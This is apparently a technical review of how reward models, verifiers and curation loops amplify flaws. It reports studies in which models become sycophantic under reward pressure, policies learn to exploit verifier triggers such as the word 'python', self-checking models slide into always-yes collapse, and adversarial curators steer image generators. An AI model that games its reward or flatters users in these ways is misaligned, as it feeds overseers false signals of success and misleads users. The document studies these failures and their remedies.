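### Testing the covariance rule on sycophancy

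The covariance rule predicts which traits a reward model will amplify. Shapira and colleagues tested it on questions with known answers, using prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers by instructing the chatbot to agree with the user and 64 by instructing it to be accurate, then scored all 128 with open reward models.

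The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so using a larger model within this range did not fix the problem. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the chatbot than when the user only suggested an answer.

Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts by whether the reward favored agreement or correction, and applied best-of-n to answers from a different language model. As n increased, sycophancy rose where the reward favored agreement and fell where it favored correction. The rule predicted both directions correctly, but their text gives no figures for the size of the changes. The same language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

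The same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so some agreement between prediction and outcome was expected. The test also showed that a tilt measured on one model's answers carried over to another's. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain, because a model told to agree may also sound warmer or more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment.

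The paper attributes the bias to the people who compare answers, who may prefer a supportive answer or share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute to the bias, it should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, but the paper leaves this as a conjecture.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of a task. When the task was to open the middle drawer, training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success instead raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6 points.

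Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer no higher than opening the right one. But most failures made little progress and scored low, so opening the wrong drawer still scored well above average, which is enough for a behavior to spread under the reweighting rule. The usual checks did not reveal the problem because the success rate rose and Robometer's scores generally separated successes from failures.

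Before training on a second task, stacking colored cubes, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-cube stacks would become more common in one of three arrangements. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, while training eliminated such stacks in the other two.

### Remedies for a single round

Once developers know which trait a reward model favors, they can subtract a penalty for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest one that keeps sycophancy from rising. With m₁ as the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ as that of the rest, the penalty on agreeing with a false claim is

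λ = (1/β)·log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is below m₀

This divides the weight of every agreeing answer by m₁/m₀, so both groups have the same average weight and the share of agreeing answers doesn't change. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other correction with this effect stays closer in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would have produced.

They did not test the correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. To apply such a penalty, developers need a detector for agreement and must know which of the users' claims are false. Strong selection could also exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty only holds sycophancy at the original model's level.

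Luo and colleagues changed the score by editing each recording to put objects the instruction didn't mention back in their starting positions, then scoring it again. Opening the wrong drawer no longer added to the score, and the rate of this mistake rose by only 1.9 points while the success rate rose by 14.1. The method needs no labels, but it requires knowing what kind of mistake to look for.

Developers can use an *ensemble*, which combines the scores of several reward models, without first identifying the flaw. Combining scores reduces the errors that differ between models but not the errors they share. In the example with equal normals, half of the proxy gain was real. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, averaging five of them raises the real share of the gain to 62.5%, and adding more models can't raise it above 67%. The common part can be large when the models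 learn from the same human comparisons. In the protein experiments described earlier, the search still found over-scored sequences even with an ensemble of 20 predictors.

Limits on how far selection may move the model don't depend on knowing the flaw either, but they differ greatly in strength. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average of (w(x) − 1)² under the original model, so it penalizes large weights much more heavily than KL does. Suppose one answer in a million has a serious flaw and a developer sets each kind of limit at the amount that best-of-4 uses. The table shows how common the flaw could become in the worst case:

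| Limit | Largest possible share of flawed answers |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 0.64 | 6% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1.29 | 0.1% |
| Weight of 4 on any answer | 0.0004% |

A chi-squared limit of C also keeps the average error from rising by more than √(C·Var(X)). Provided the error has finite variance, this rules out the gains that Kwa and colleagues found were possible with almost no KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

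Stricter limits also restrict how much more common good answers can become. Under a maximum weight of 4, an excellent answer that the model gives one time in a million can't appear more than four times in a million, however reliable the reward model is.

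## Images curated by users and fed back into training

Best-of-n selects only once, but users of image generators can repeat the selection without meaning to. Midjourney, for example, shows four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. Researchers collected these enlarged pictures in a dataset called JourneyDB, and a generator trained on it learns from the pictures that users of an earlier generator picked. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens after many rounds of such selection and training.

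They assume that each picture x has a reward r(x), which measures how much users like it. It is easier to work with a(x) = e^(r(x)), which we can call the picture's *appeal*. A user who sees K pictures picks one at random, in proportion to appeal:

chance of picking x = a(x) / (total appeal of the K pictures)

A picture with an appeal of 3 is therefore three times as likely to be picked as one with an appeal of 1. The next generator is fitted to the picks, so the selection weight of a picture is

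w(x) = average of K·a(x) / (a(x) + total appeal of K − 1 other samples)

This weight is always below K. As K grows, it approaches a(x)/ā, where ā is the average appeal of the current generator's pictures. Showing more pictures therefore strengthens selection only up to this limit, whereas best-of-n keeps getting stricter as n rises.

### Three rounds with four kinds of picture

Suppose a generator makes images of castles, forests, beaches and streets. Castles and forests have an appeal of 3, beaches 2 and streets 1. When each pick is made from many candidates, each round multiplies every category's share of the images by its appeal, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

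| Round | Castles | Forests | Beaches | Streets | Average appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 60.0% | 1.55 |
| 1 | 9.7% | 19.4% | 32.3% | 38.7% | 1.90 |
| 2 | 15.3% | 30.5% | 33.9% | 20.3% | 2.25 |
| 3 | 20.3% | 40.6% | 30.1% | 9.0% | 2.52 |
| Limit | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 |

Beaches become more common at first because their appeal is above average. Once the average appeal passes 2, they decline and eventually disappear, even though users still like them. The loop is slower with four candidates per pick, and after three rounds it produces 16% castles, 32% forests, 35% beaches and 17% streets.

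With many candidates, t rounds of picks multiply the original probabilities by e^(t·r(x)). Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is also the exact solution of training against a reward model with a KL penalty of strength 1/t. Three rounds are therefore equivalent to preference training with a penalty of 1/3, and ten rounds to a penalty of 1/10. The penalty weakens with each round without anyone choosing its strength or having to fit a reward model.

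### What the theorems prove and assume

With many candidates, the covariance rule gives the rise in average appeal as the variance of appeal divided by its mean. For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

rise in average appeal ≥ ((K − 1)/K)·Var(a)/a*

where a* is the highest appeal among the first generator's pictures. In round one of the example, this guarantees a rise of 0.18, and the actual rise is 0.35.

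The average can never exceed a*, so its rises add up to a finite total and the variance must shrink to zero. The loop can't settle at a level below a*, because the share of pictures near the top never falls. If the first generator gives the top level a positive probability, the limit is the first generator restricted to its highest-reward pictures. Castles and forests keep their original odds of 1 to 2 under the equal-weight rule.

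These results assume unlimited samples and a model that can match any distribution. With finite samples, genetic drift would slowly change the odds of a castle versus a forest and could eventually eliminate one or the other. A real network may also fail to reproduce what users liked about the pictures they picked, or may generalize to pictures that the first generator would never have made.

The assumption that the reward has an upper bound is mild, but the loop converges to a varied set of favorites only if many pictures also share the highest reward. Real rewards probably differ at least slightly between any two pictures, so the loop would keep narrowing toward the single best one.

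The original theory also assumes that all users have the same tastes. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) allows tastes to vary. With many candidates, a picture's weight then depends on its average appeal across users, where appeal is the exponential of reward. Suppose half the users give a picture a reward of 2 and the other half −2. Its average appeal is 3.76, higher than the 2.72 of a picture that gets a reward of 1 from everyone. The loop can therefore favor divisive pictures over ones with a higher average reward.

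### How much reference data changes

Developers can mix in reference data, such as human-made pictures or samples from the first generator. If α is its share of the training set, the update becomes

p_next(x) = α·p_ref(x) + (1 − α)·p(x)·w(x)

Each kind of picture then keeps at least a fraction α of its reference share. For the four kinds above, with many candidates and the first generator as the reference, the loop settles at these shares:

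| Reference data | Castles | Forests | Beaches | Streets | Average appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 55.9% | 7.2% | 8.9% | 2.75 |
| 50% | 11.2% | 22.4% | 25.9% | 40.5% | 1.93 |
| 90% | 5.5% | 11.1% | 25.7% | 57.6% | 1.59 |

Even 10% keeps beaches and streets from disappearing completely, but keeping the shares close to the original ones takes far more than 10% and loses most of the gain in appeal.

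Ferbach and colleagues also bound how far the loop can drift. Because no weight exceeds K, no picture can become more than α/(1 − K(1 − α)) times as likely as in the reference, provided that curated pictures make up less than 1/K of the mix. The KL divergence from the reference is at most the logarithm of this factor. With four candidates, the factor is 1.5 when 10% of the data is curated and 4 when 20% is, and the bound no longer applies at 25%. Below 25%, the bound holds for any number of rounds, whereas the quantilizer's bound weakens with every round.

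The average appeal still improves on the reference. Ferbach and colleagues prove a gain of at least α²(1 − α)·((K − 1)/K)·Var(a)/a*, with the variance taken under the reference. This lower bound is largest when a third of the data is curated and vanishes as the reference share approaches zero, even though the actual gain in the example keeps growing. When there are many candidates, Zhao and colleagues prove a long-run lower bound of (1 − α)·Var(a)/a*, which does grow with the curated share. At an even mix, this bound is only 0.09, while the actual gain is 0.38.

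Zhao and colleagues also show that the loop converges to the same limit from any starting point if the reference share exceeds (K − 1)/K, which is 75% for four candidates. For any finite K, it is not known whether the loop always converges below this share. With unlimited candidates, any positive share is enough in cases like the example, so the 75% may reflect the proof method more than a real threshold.

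Reference data also limits the damage from small errors in the reward. Suppose users like forests more than castles by 0.005, but an error raises the reward of castles by 0.01. Without reference data, the model would converge to all castles instead of all forests, though slowly. If castles started half as common as forests, they would need about 140 rounds just to overtake them. With four candidates and 90% reference data, Zhao and colleagues' bound implies that such an error can never move more than about 0.2% of the probability.

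### Model collapse without selection

*Model collapse* usually refers to a different process, in which developers train each generator on unselected outputs of the previous one. Every output then has a weight of 1, so the damage comes only from genetic drift and imperfect fitting. Rare kinds of images tend to disappear first.

Ferbach and colleagues credit Alemohammad and colleagues and Shumailov and colleagues with the first evidence that models trained only on their own outputs degrade severely. Bertrand and colleagues then proved that training stays stable near the best fit to the real data if less than a third of the mix is synthetic. Ferbach and colleagues extended the proof to any synthetic share, provided the best model fits the real data closely enough. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in experiments that accumulating old data, instead of replacing it each round, also avoids collapse.

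Real data has a weaker effect when users select the images. Even if the generator matched the real distribution, the next round of picks would move it away again. The loop settles at a compromise between the real data and what users pick.

### Planes, moons and a confident classifier

Ferbach and colleagues first tested the theory on points in a plane. In one dataset, the points formed eight clusters, and the reward was highest within a fixed distance of one cluster's center. They kept the reward equal throughout that region so that the samples would not shrink to a single point. Over five rounds of training on curated samples alone, the model concentrated on the favored cluster. In a second dataset, with two crescent-shaped groups, it concentrated on the favored crescent. When they mixed in an equal amount of real data, the model still covered the rest of each dataset while producing more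 points in the favored region.

The next experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, and simulated picks reduced these to 2,500 for training. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds.

In another test, the reward was 15 times the classifier's confidence in whichever class it judged most likely. This reward didn't target any particular class, yet the class shares became more and more unequal. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the loop amplified that difference. If one class typically had a confidence of 0.99 and another 0.97, then with many candidates the odds between them would change by a factor of 1.35 per round, or about 20 over ten rounds.

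Chance is unlikely to explain the shift in class shares. Random variation from refitting to 2,500 images would typically move a class's share by about two percentage points in ten rounds, and the direction would differ between runs, but three independent runs gave similar curves. Training on a mix with two-thirds real data kept the classes roughly even while the average reward still rose.

Precision, which measures how realistic the images are, rose in all three CIFAR-10 settings, including the two where the class shares became unequal. Checking individual images would therefore have missed the imbalance.

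### Curators who disagree

Some picks may come from people who want to damage the generator. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick unpopular outputs on a rival's platform. If they make a share φ of the picks, and b(x) is the appeal that the pictures have for them, then with many candidates

change in average appeal to genuine users = (1 − φ)·Var(a)/ā + φ·Cov(a, b)/b̄

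So malicious picks don't harm this average if they correlate positively with genuine tastes. If the correlation is negative, the outcome depends on the number of malicious picks.

Suppose the malicious users in the earlier example reverse the appeals, giving streets 3, beaches 2, and castles and forests 1. They would need to make 61% of the picks to lower the average appeal in round one. But once castles and forests dominate, streets and beaches stand out to the malicious users, who then need only more than 25% of the picks to keep those images from disappearing. A minority too small to stop the early progress can therefore still keep the loop from producing only the genuine users' favorites.

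Wei and Zhang designed attacks that make this covariance as negative as possible while staying close enough to users' real tastes to avoid detection. They simulated CIFAR-10 users who liked airplanes most and trucks least, and targeted 20% of the comparisons between images. With random flips, the generator still made a reasonable share of airplanes and automobiles, though results varied widely between runs. With flips chosen by the attack, it mostly made horses, ships and trucks, the three least popular classes.

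Adding real data moved the output toward the real mix of classes but did not restore the users' preferences. The update rule predicts this, because reference data pulls the generator toward that data, whatever users want.

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies non-malicious disagreement in a loop where a model's owner selects outputs first and the public selects afterward. If the two share some top choices, only those survive. If they share none, Falahati and colleagues conclude that the owner's favorites survive and the public only decides among them. That conclusion depends on how they combine the two selections. If both selections multiplied the probabilities in every round, with many candidates, the output with the highest sum of the two rewards would win, and it might be neither side's favorite.

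Generators can also train on each other's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that when they do, training one model on more human-curated data can make that model match its users' preferences less well in the long run.

### Tastes that follow the pictures

Users may also come to like what they see often. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this by moving users' tastes a little toward the generator's average output after each round. Without reference data, any single output can then be a fixed point, where the generator makes only that output and users like it best.

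An extreme case shows how an early lead can decide the outcome. Suppose two styles are equally good and users' tastes always match the mix they last saw. One style starts at 55%. With many candidates and the choice strength Wei and colleagues use in their main experiments, its share rises to 67%, then 92%, then 99.9%. The other style would have become dominant if it had started at 55%.

Reference data split evenly between the styles can prevent this. With 50% reference data, the leading style still settles at a share of about 73%. With more than roughly 71% reference data, the lead fades and each style returns to half.

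The general theorems cover less than this. The lock-in theorem applies only if the eventual winner already has more than three-quarters of the probability and tastes are close to it. The theorem that guarantees a single outcome requires more than 99.7% reference data, even when users choose much less sharply than in the experiments.

Most of the support therefore comes from the experiments. On CIFAR-10, with all classes starting near 10%, an initial preference for airplanes raised their share above 95% in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats similarly shifted the mix toward cats. With 90% reference data, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

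These runs are weak evidence about the effect of shifting tastes, however, because tastes moved only 1% of the way toward the current output in each round. When Wei and colleagues raised this to 30%, airplanes took over more slowly. Tastes first moved toward the even mix that users were seeing, which weakened selection, and then sharpened again as airplanes became common.

The mix of reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to keep a share of at least 8% each, even though users preferred airplanes. With 50% reference data, an even mix of all ten classes left these four with shares between 5.9% and 7.7%. With 33% reference data, a mix designed to protect them left each with between 8.4% and 11.3%. An even mix also met the target at 80% reference data, but under the paper's assumed collection costs, it was about 50% more expensive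 than the designed mix.

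## Repeated rounds with a flawed checker or a retrained reward model

People who pick images choose the ones they like, but a program that checks a model's outputs can make the same kind of error every time. The loop then trains the model on that error in each round.

### Where a biased filter leads

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a refitting loop that starts with a small amount of real data. Each round generates new data from the current model, discards what a verifier rejects, and refits the model to the rest. The main results are for linear regression and build on a simpler case, estimating the mean of a bell curve whose width is known.

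Suppose the true mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and a small real sample has given a poor estimate of −1. The verifier accepts any value between −1 and 2. Each round draws values from a bell curve around the current estimate, and the average of the accepted values becomes the next estimate. With unlimited samples, this gives:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
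| Estimate | −1.00 | −0.21 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Error | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The estimate moves toward 0.5, the midpoint of the accepted range. It passes the true value on the way, so stopping after two rounds would leave a quarter of the final error.

While the estimate is below the midpoint, the filter removes more low values than high ones, so the average rises. Shifting the estimate by a small amount δ shifts the next one by only v·δ, where v is the variance of the accepted values. Filtering always keeps v below 1, the variance of the full curve. Two runs with different starting points therefore get closer in every round and converge to the same estimate, which makes the update a *contraction*. Near the midpoint in this example, v is 0.55. A stricter verifier that accepts only values from 0 to 1 has the same midpoint but a v of 0.08, so it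 reaches the same wrong answer in far fewer rounds.

In the regression version, the verifier has its own center θ_c for the coefficients and accepts a data point (x, y) if y is close enough to what θ_c predicts. If θ_k is the model's estimate after k rounds, Yi and colleagues prove that

average of ‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k)·(average of ‖θ_0 − θ_c‖²) + sampling noise

with ρ below 1. The noise vanishes if the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit. The true coefficients don't appear in this bound. The real data affects only the starting point θ_0, whose influence shrinks every round.

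If θ_c is correct, the estimate keeps improving and converges to the true value. A mildly biased verifier helps at first, because discarding implausible samples removes much of the noise from the small real sample, but progress stops or reverses once the bias dominates. With a strongly biased verifier, the estimate ends further from the true value than it started. A verifier that rejects only values that are too low has no midpoint, so the estimate rises indefinitely.

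These results depend on the refit as well as the filter. With an exact refit, a fixed yes-or-no filter has no effect after the first round, so the estimate in the example would stay at −0.21. Refitting a full bell curve each time produces new values outside the accepted range, which the filter then removes. A neural network probably falls between these two cases.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. In each round, they kept the 10% of images per digit that a second network rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.6 for one trained on all 60,000 real digits. The second network had been trained on those 60,000 digits, so the loop was passing information from the full dataset to the generator. When the second network was trained on fewer real digits, the generator stopped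 improving early or began to get worse.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Most evidence on flawed verifiers for language models comes from gradient reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and concludes that the kind of error matters more than the error rate.

Suppose a verifier accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share g of correct ones, purely at random. The average reward for a correct answer then exceeds the average for a wrong one by

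J = 1 − f − g

Theory predicts that the model learns at a speed proportional to J, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. Models often tolerate many random errors in the verdicts. When researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a set of math problems, compared with 75.9% with correct verdicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where J is still 0.4, so the outcome depends on more than J.

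For refitting, the reweighting rule gives the same threshold. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by (1 − g)/f, which is above 1 exactly when J is positive. Because the speed now depends on this ratio, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. For example, J is 0.5 both when f is 0 and g is 0.5 and when f is 0.5 and g is 0. In the first case, the checker accepts no wrong answers and only wastes samples, while in the second, half of the wrong answers enter the training data. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) supports this for models fine-tuned on their own programs. It describes changing the filter while keeping the training method fixed, and attributes the difference in results to precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct.

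Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that depend on what the model writes. They added controlled mistakes to a correct verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on new sums.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
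| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

False rejections, even systematic ones, mostly slowed learning, because a model can stop doing whatever the verifier rejects. In an extreme test where the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that made the language detector misidentify the language. This classification also counts random errors as a delay, which understates their effect on the OLMo run that finished 13.5 points behind.

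Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every attempt earned a reward by about step 50. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, so learning stalled. When the word "Certainly" triggered false acceptances, the models opened with it and otherwise reasoned mostly as before. Qwen could still solve 90.0% of the sums at least once in 16 attempts, close to the 91.0% it reached with a correct verifier. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote code-like text followed by an invented result, and the share of sums Qwen could solve at least once in 16 attempts fell to 4.0%.

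To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is how much better or worse than average the attempts containing it really are. They then trained separate OLMo models with various three-word phrases as triggers. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
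| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that appear with correct work spread along with it, and accuracy stops at an intermediate level. A common phrase that appears with wrong answers ruins the model. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. A rarer such phrase can disappear before it spreads.

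The initial error rate poorly predicts how training turns out. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer lowered the initial rate of false acceptances but gave worse results, especially for OLMo. As the reweighting rule would predict, an instruction-tuned Qwen model trained normally despite the "python" trigger because it never wrote the word.

Using a correct verifier on some steps helped, but how often it was needed depended on the failure. For the runs that had plateaued, one step in ten was enough, and they then looked only delayed. The run that had collapsed still did so at that rate, slightly more slowly, and needed the correct verifier on every second step. The models usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted everything, so all further learning came from the steps that used the correct verifier.

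These proportions don't apply to refitting, where one round changes the model much more than one gradient step does. With unlimited samples and an exact refit, a single round with a correct verifier would remove every wrong answer. The trigger could also survive that round, in correct answers that contain it.

In practice, verifiers both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based math checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. Language models used as judges tend to accept too much, and models in training learn to exploit this. In one run, 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:", and in another study 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with an answer key also produces systematic false acceptances, because lucky guesses pass. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training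 by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a refitting loop that recalculates every arithmetic step to exclude such guesses, and attributes the continued rise in accuracy across rounds to this check.

### Blind spots and models that check themselves

A verifier's error rate can also change as the model it checks improves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studied *cascades*, in which a cheap model answers each question and a stronger one checks the answer and replaces it if necessary. Developers can then fine-tune the cheap model on the replacements, which is refitting, though on another model's answers.

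The researchers measured the verifier's blind spot, the share of wrong answers it accepts when it can't see the answer key. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier on grade-school math, the blind spot grew from 12% when a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote the answers to 55% when a 14-billion-parameter model did. They attribute this to stronger models making subtler mistakes. On harder problems, using GPT-4.1 as the verifier cut the blind spot for a 7-billion-parameter model from 42% to about 5%. But it rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, so it also rejected correct answers, which offset much of the benefit.

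In the training loop with the 7-billion-parameter model, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, compared with about 13% without training. Fine-tuning on the replacements made the cheap model worse with every teacher tested, and the decline did not appear in any of the verifier's figures. Each training result comes from a single run, but the gap is far wider than chance is likely to produce.

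Rajput and colleagues also considered a loop that does improve the model. It gets no corrections for wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so they expect the error to level off at or below

initial error rate × initial blind spot

In their simulation, these were 44% and 76%, which puts the limit at 33%. Training on corrections alone lowered the delivered error to 25%. When the training data also included accepted answers, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the error was 30%, because the model also trained on its undetected mistakes. The verifier's estimate of the error was about 5% in both cases. Using four verifiers with independent blind spots, and rejecting an answer if any of them flagged it, reduced the error from training on corrections alone to 14%.

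A model that checks its own answers can raise its score by becoming less strict. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) used gradient reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. The model used the same weights to write answers and to check them against a list of requirements. Within 400 steps, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, a failure the researchers call *always-yes collapse*.

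They give two causes. The model tends to overrate answers it finds easy to write, and each update toward a higher reward can also make the verifier more lenient. Another of their experiments suggests the second cause matters more. When the initial model served as a separate verifier, with the same biases but fixed weights, accuracy was still 73.8% after 200 steps.

Dash and colleagues stabilized the shared model by also training it to judge labeled examples and its own recent answers, taking several votes on each requirement, and penalizing it for approving answers that had failed. This raised accuracy to 77.0% after 100 steps. A separate 20-billion-parameter verifier did better, reaching 82.4% after 200 steps.

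Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer can also fail. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes this self-assessed reward rising to its maximum while accuracy falls, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. The collapse appears only when training uses many problems, and Ding traces it to the parameters they share. In a small network, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse.

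When refitting a model, developers can use a frozen copy of it to check all the answers in a round, so training can't make that round's verdicts more lenient. Later verdicts can still become more lenient if the newly trained model is the next verifier. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that self-verification improved after one round of training on a model's own judgments, but this is little evidence of what happens over many rounds. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes bringing in outside information by training the verifier to imitate a copy of itself that is given the reference solution.

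### Reward models retrained on fresh outputs

Developers can also correct the score as the loop runs. Suppose one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in a reward model. Then 1,000 comparisons of two answers each contain about two exploits, too few to teach the reward model much. If training raises the share of exploits to 30%, the next 1,000 comparisons contain about 600. A new reward model can then learn to score the exploit low, provided the people comparing the answers recognize it.

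Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this with gradient reinforcement learning in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a much smaller reward model, and optimized a 410-million-parameter chatbot against it.

Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round, and training on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than the alternatives. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Restarting the chatbot from its original weights each round was robust but limited how far optimization could go. Chatbots that built on earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

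The better reward model should also help a refitting loop, since the improvement depends on which answers people compare. Restarting from the base model is less likely to help, because the loop may still train it on the latest model's answers. In either kind of loop, retraining the reward model can't fix a flaw that the judges share.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can even reinforce errors. The chatbot's answers determine what the next reward model learns, but standard training ignores this. Their analysis, for policy gradients, shows that a chatbot looking one retraining ahead would instead maximize

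current reward + change in average reward from retraining on the answer

Accurate feedback tends to make the second term negative for an overrated answer, so a chatbot that accounted for this term would avoid such answers. A standard chatbot keeps exploiting them, and Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure *alignment collapse*.

Accurate feedback on an exploit should lower its score, so the loop should fail this way only if it has some other weakness. In the simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Giving the reward model more capacity substantially improved the standard loop. This may explain why Wolf and colleagues saw improvement where the loop could collapse in theory.

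The proposed remedy adds an estimate of the missing term. The simplest estimate is the change in an answer's score from the previous reward model to the current one. Suppose one answer's score fell from 2.5 to 2.0, while another's rose from 1.7 to 1.8. Adding each change to the current score gives 1.5 and 1.9, so the second answer ranks higher.

In their language-model experiment, they refitted a chatbot with 1 billion parameters by fine-tuning it on the highest-scoring of its eight answers to each prompt, while repeatedly retraining the last layer of the reward model. On 817 test questions, a judge preferred the corrected chatbot 242 times and the standard one 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that consulted the simulated human judge while choosing answers won 440 to 256, but developers normally don't have that information. These results favor the correction but don't by themselves show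 that the standard loop had collapsed.

Perfectly accurate feedback can still lead to diversity collapse. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, assume that developers know exactly how often people prefer each answer to each other one. The next model is then

p_next(x) ∝ p_ref(x)·e^(β·win(x))

where win(x) is the chance that people prefer x to an answer drawn from the sampling distribution. The reference p_ref is a blend of the original model and the latest one, with α as the weight on the latest. This is exponential reweighting, so the result applies more directly to refitting than to small gradient steps.

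Suppose two answers are initially equally common, and people prefer the first one 60% of the time. With β = 2, a fixed reference (α = 0) gives the first answer a share of 55%. At α = 0.9, its share settles at 88%, and at α = 1, repeated rounds push it toward 100%, even though the feedback accurately reflects people's mild preference.

Preferences can also run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. If the reference is always the latest model, the shares of the three answers keep oscillating, because each answer gains when the one it beats is common. Giving more weight to the original model or making weaker updates can restore stability. Chen and colleagues found both collapse and oscillation when they ran the formula on preferences derived from human ratings, but they did not train a language model in these tests.

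### The same error rate with opposite results

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and two verifiers each accept every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones. The first accepts wrong answers at random. The second accepts only the wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, which never appears in correct answers. At the start, both verifiers accept 36% of all answers and have a J of 0.8. The table shows the share of the model's answers that are correct with ideal refitting. In the last two columns, the verifiers also reject 10% of correct answers at random.

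| Round | Random | Systematic | Random, with rejections | Systematic, with rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 86% | 56% | 84% | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 56% | 96% | 48% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 56% | over 99.9% | 30% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 56% | over 99.9% | 5% |

Random and systematic errors look the same after the first round. With random errors, every wrong answer still has a lower weight than a correct one, so later rounds keep removing wrong answers. With systematic errors, the only wrong answers left after round one contain the phrase and always pass. They have the same weight as correct answers, so accuracy stays at 56%. If the verifier also rejects some correct answers, answers containing the phrase have the higher weight and come to dominate the model's output.

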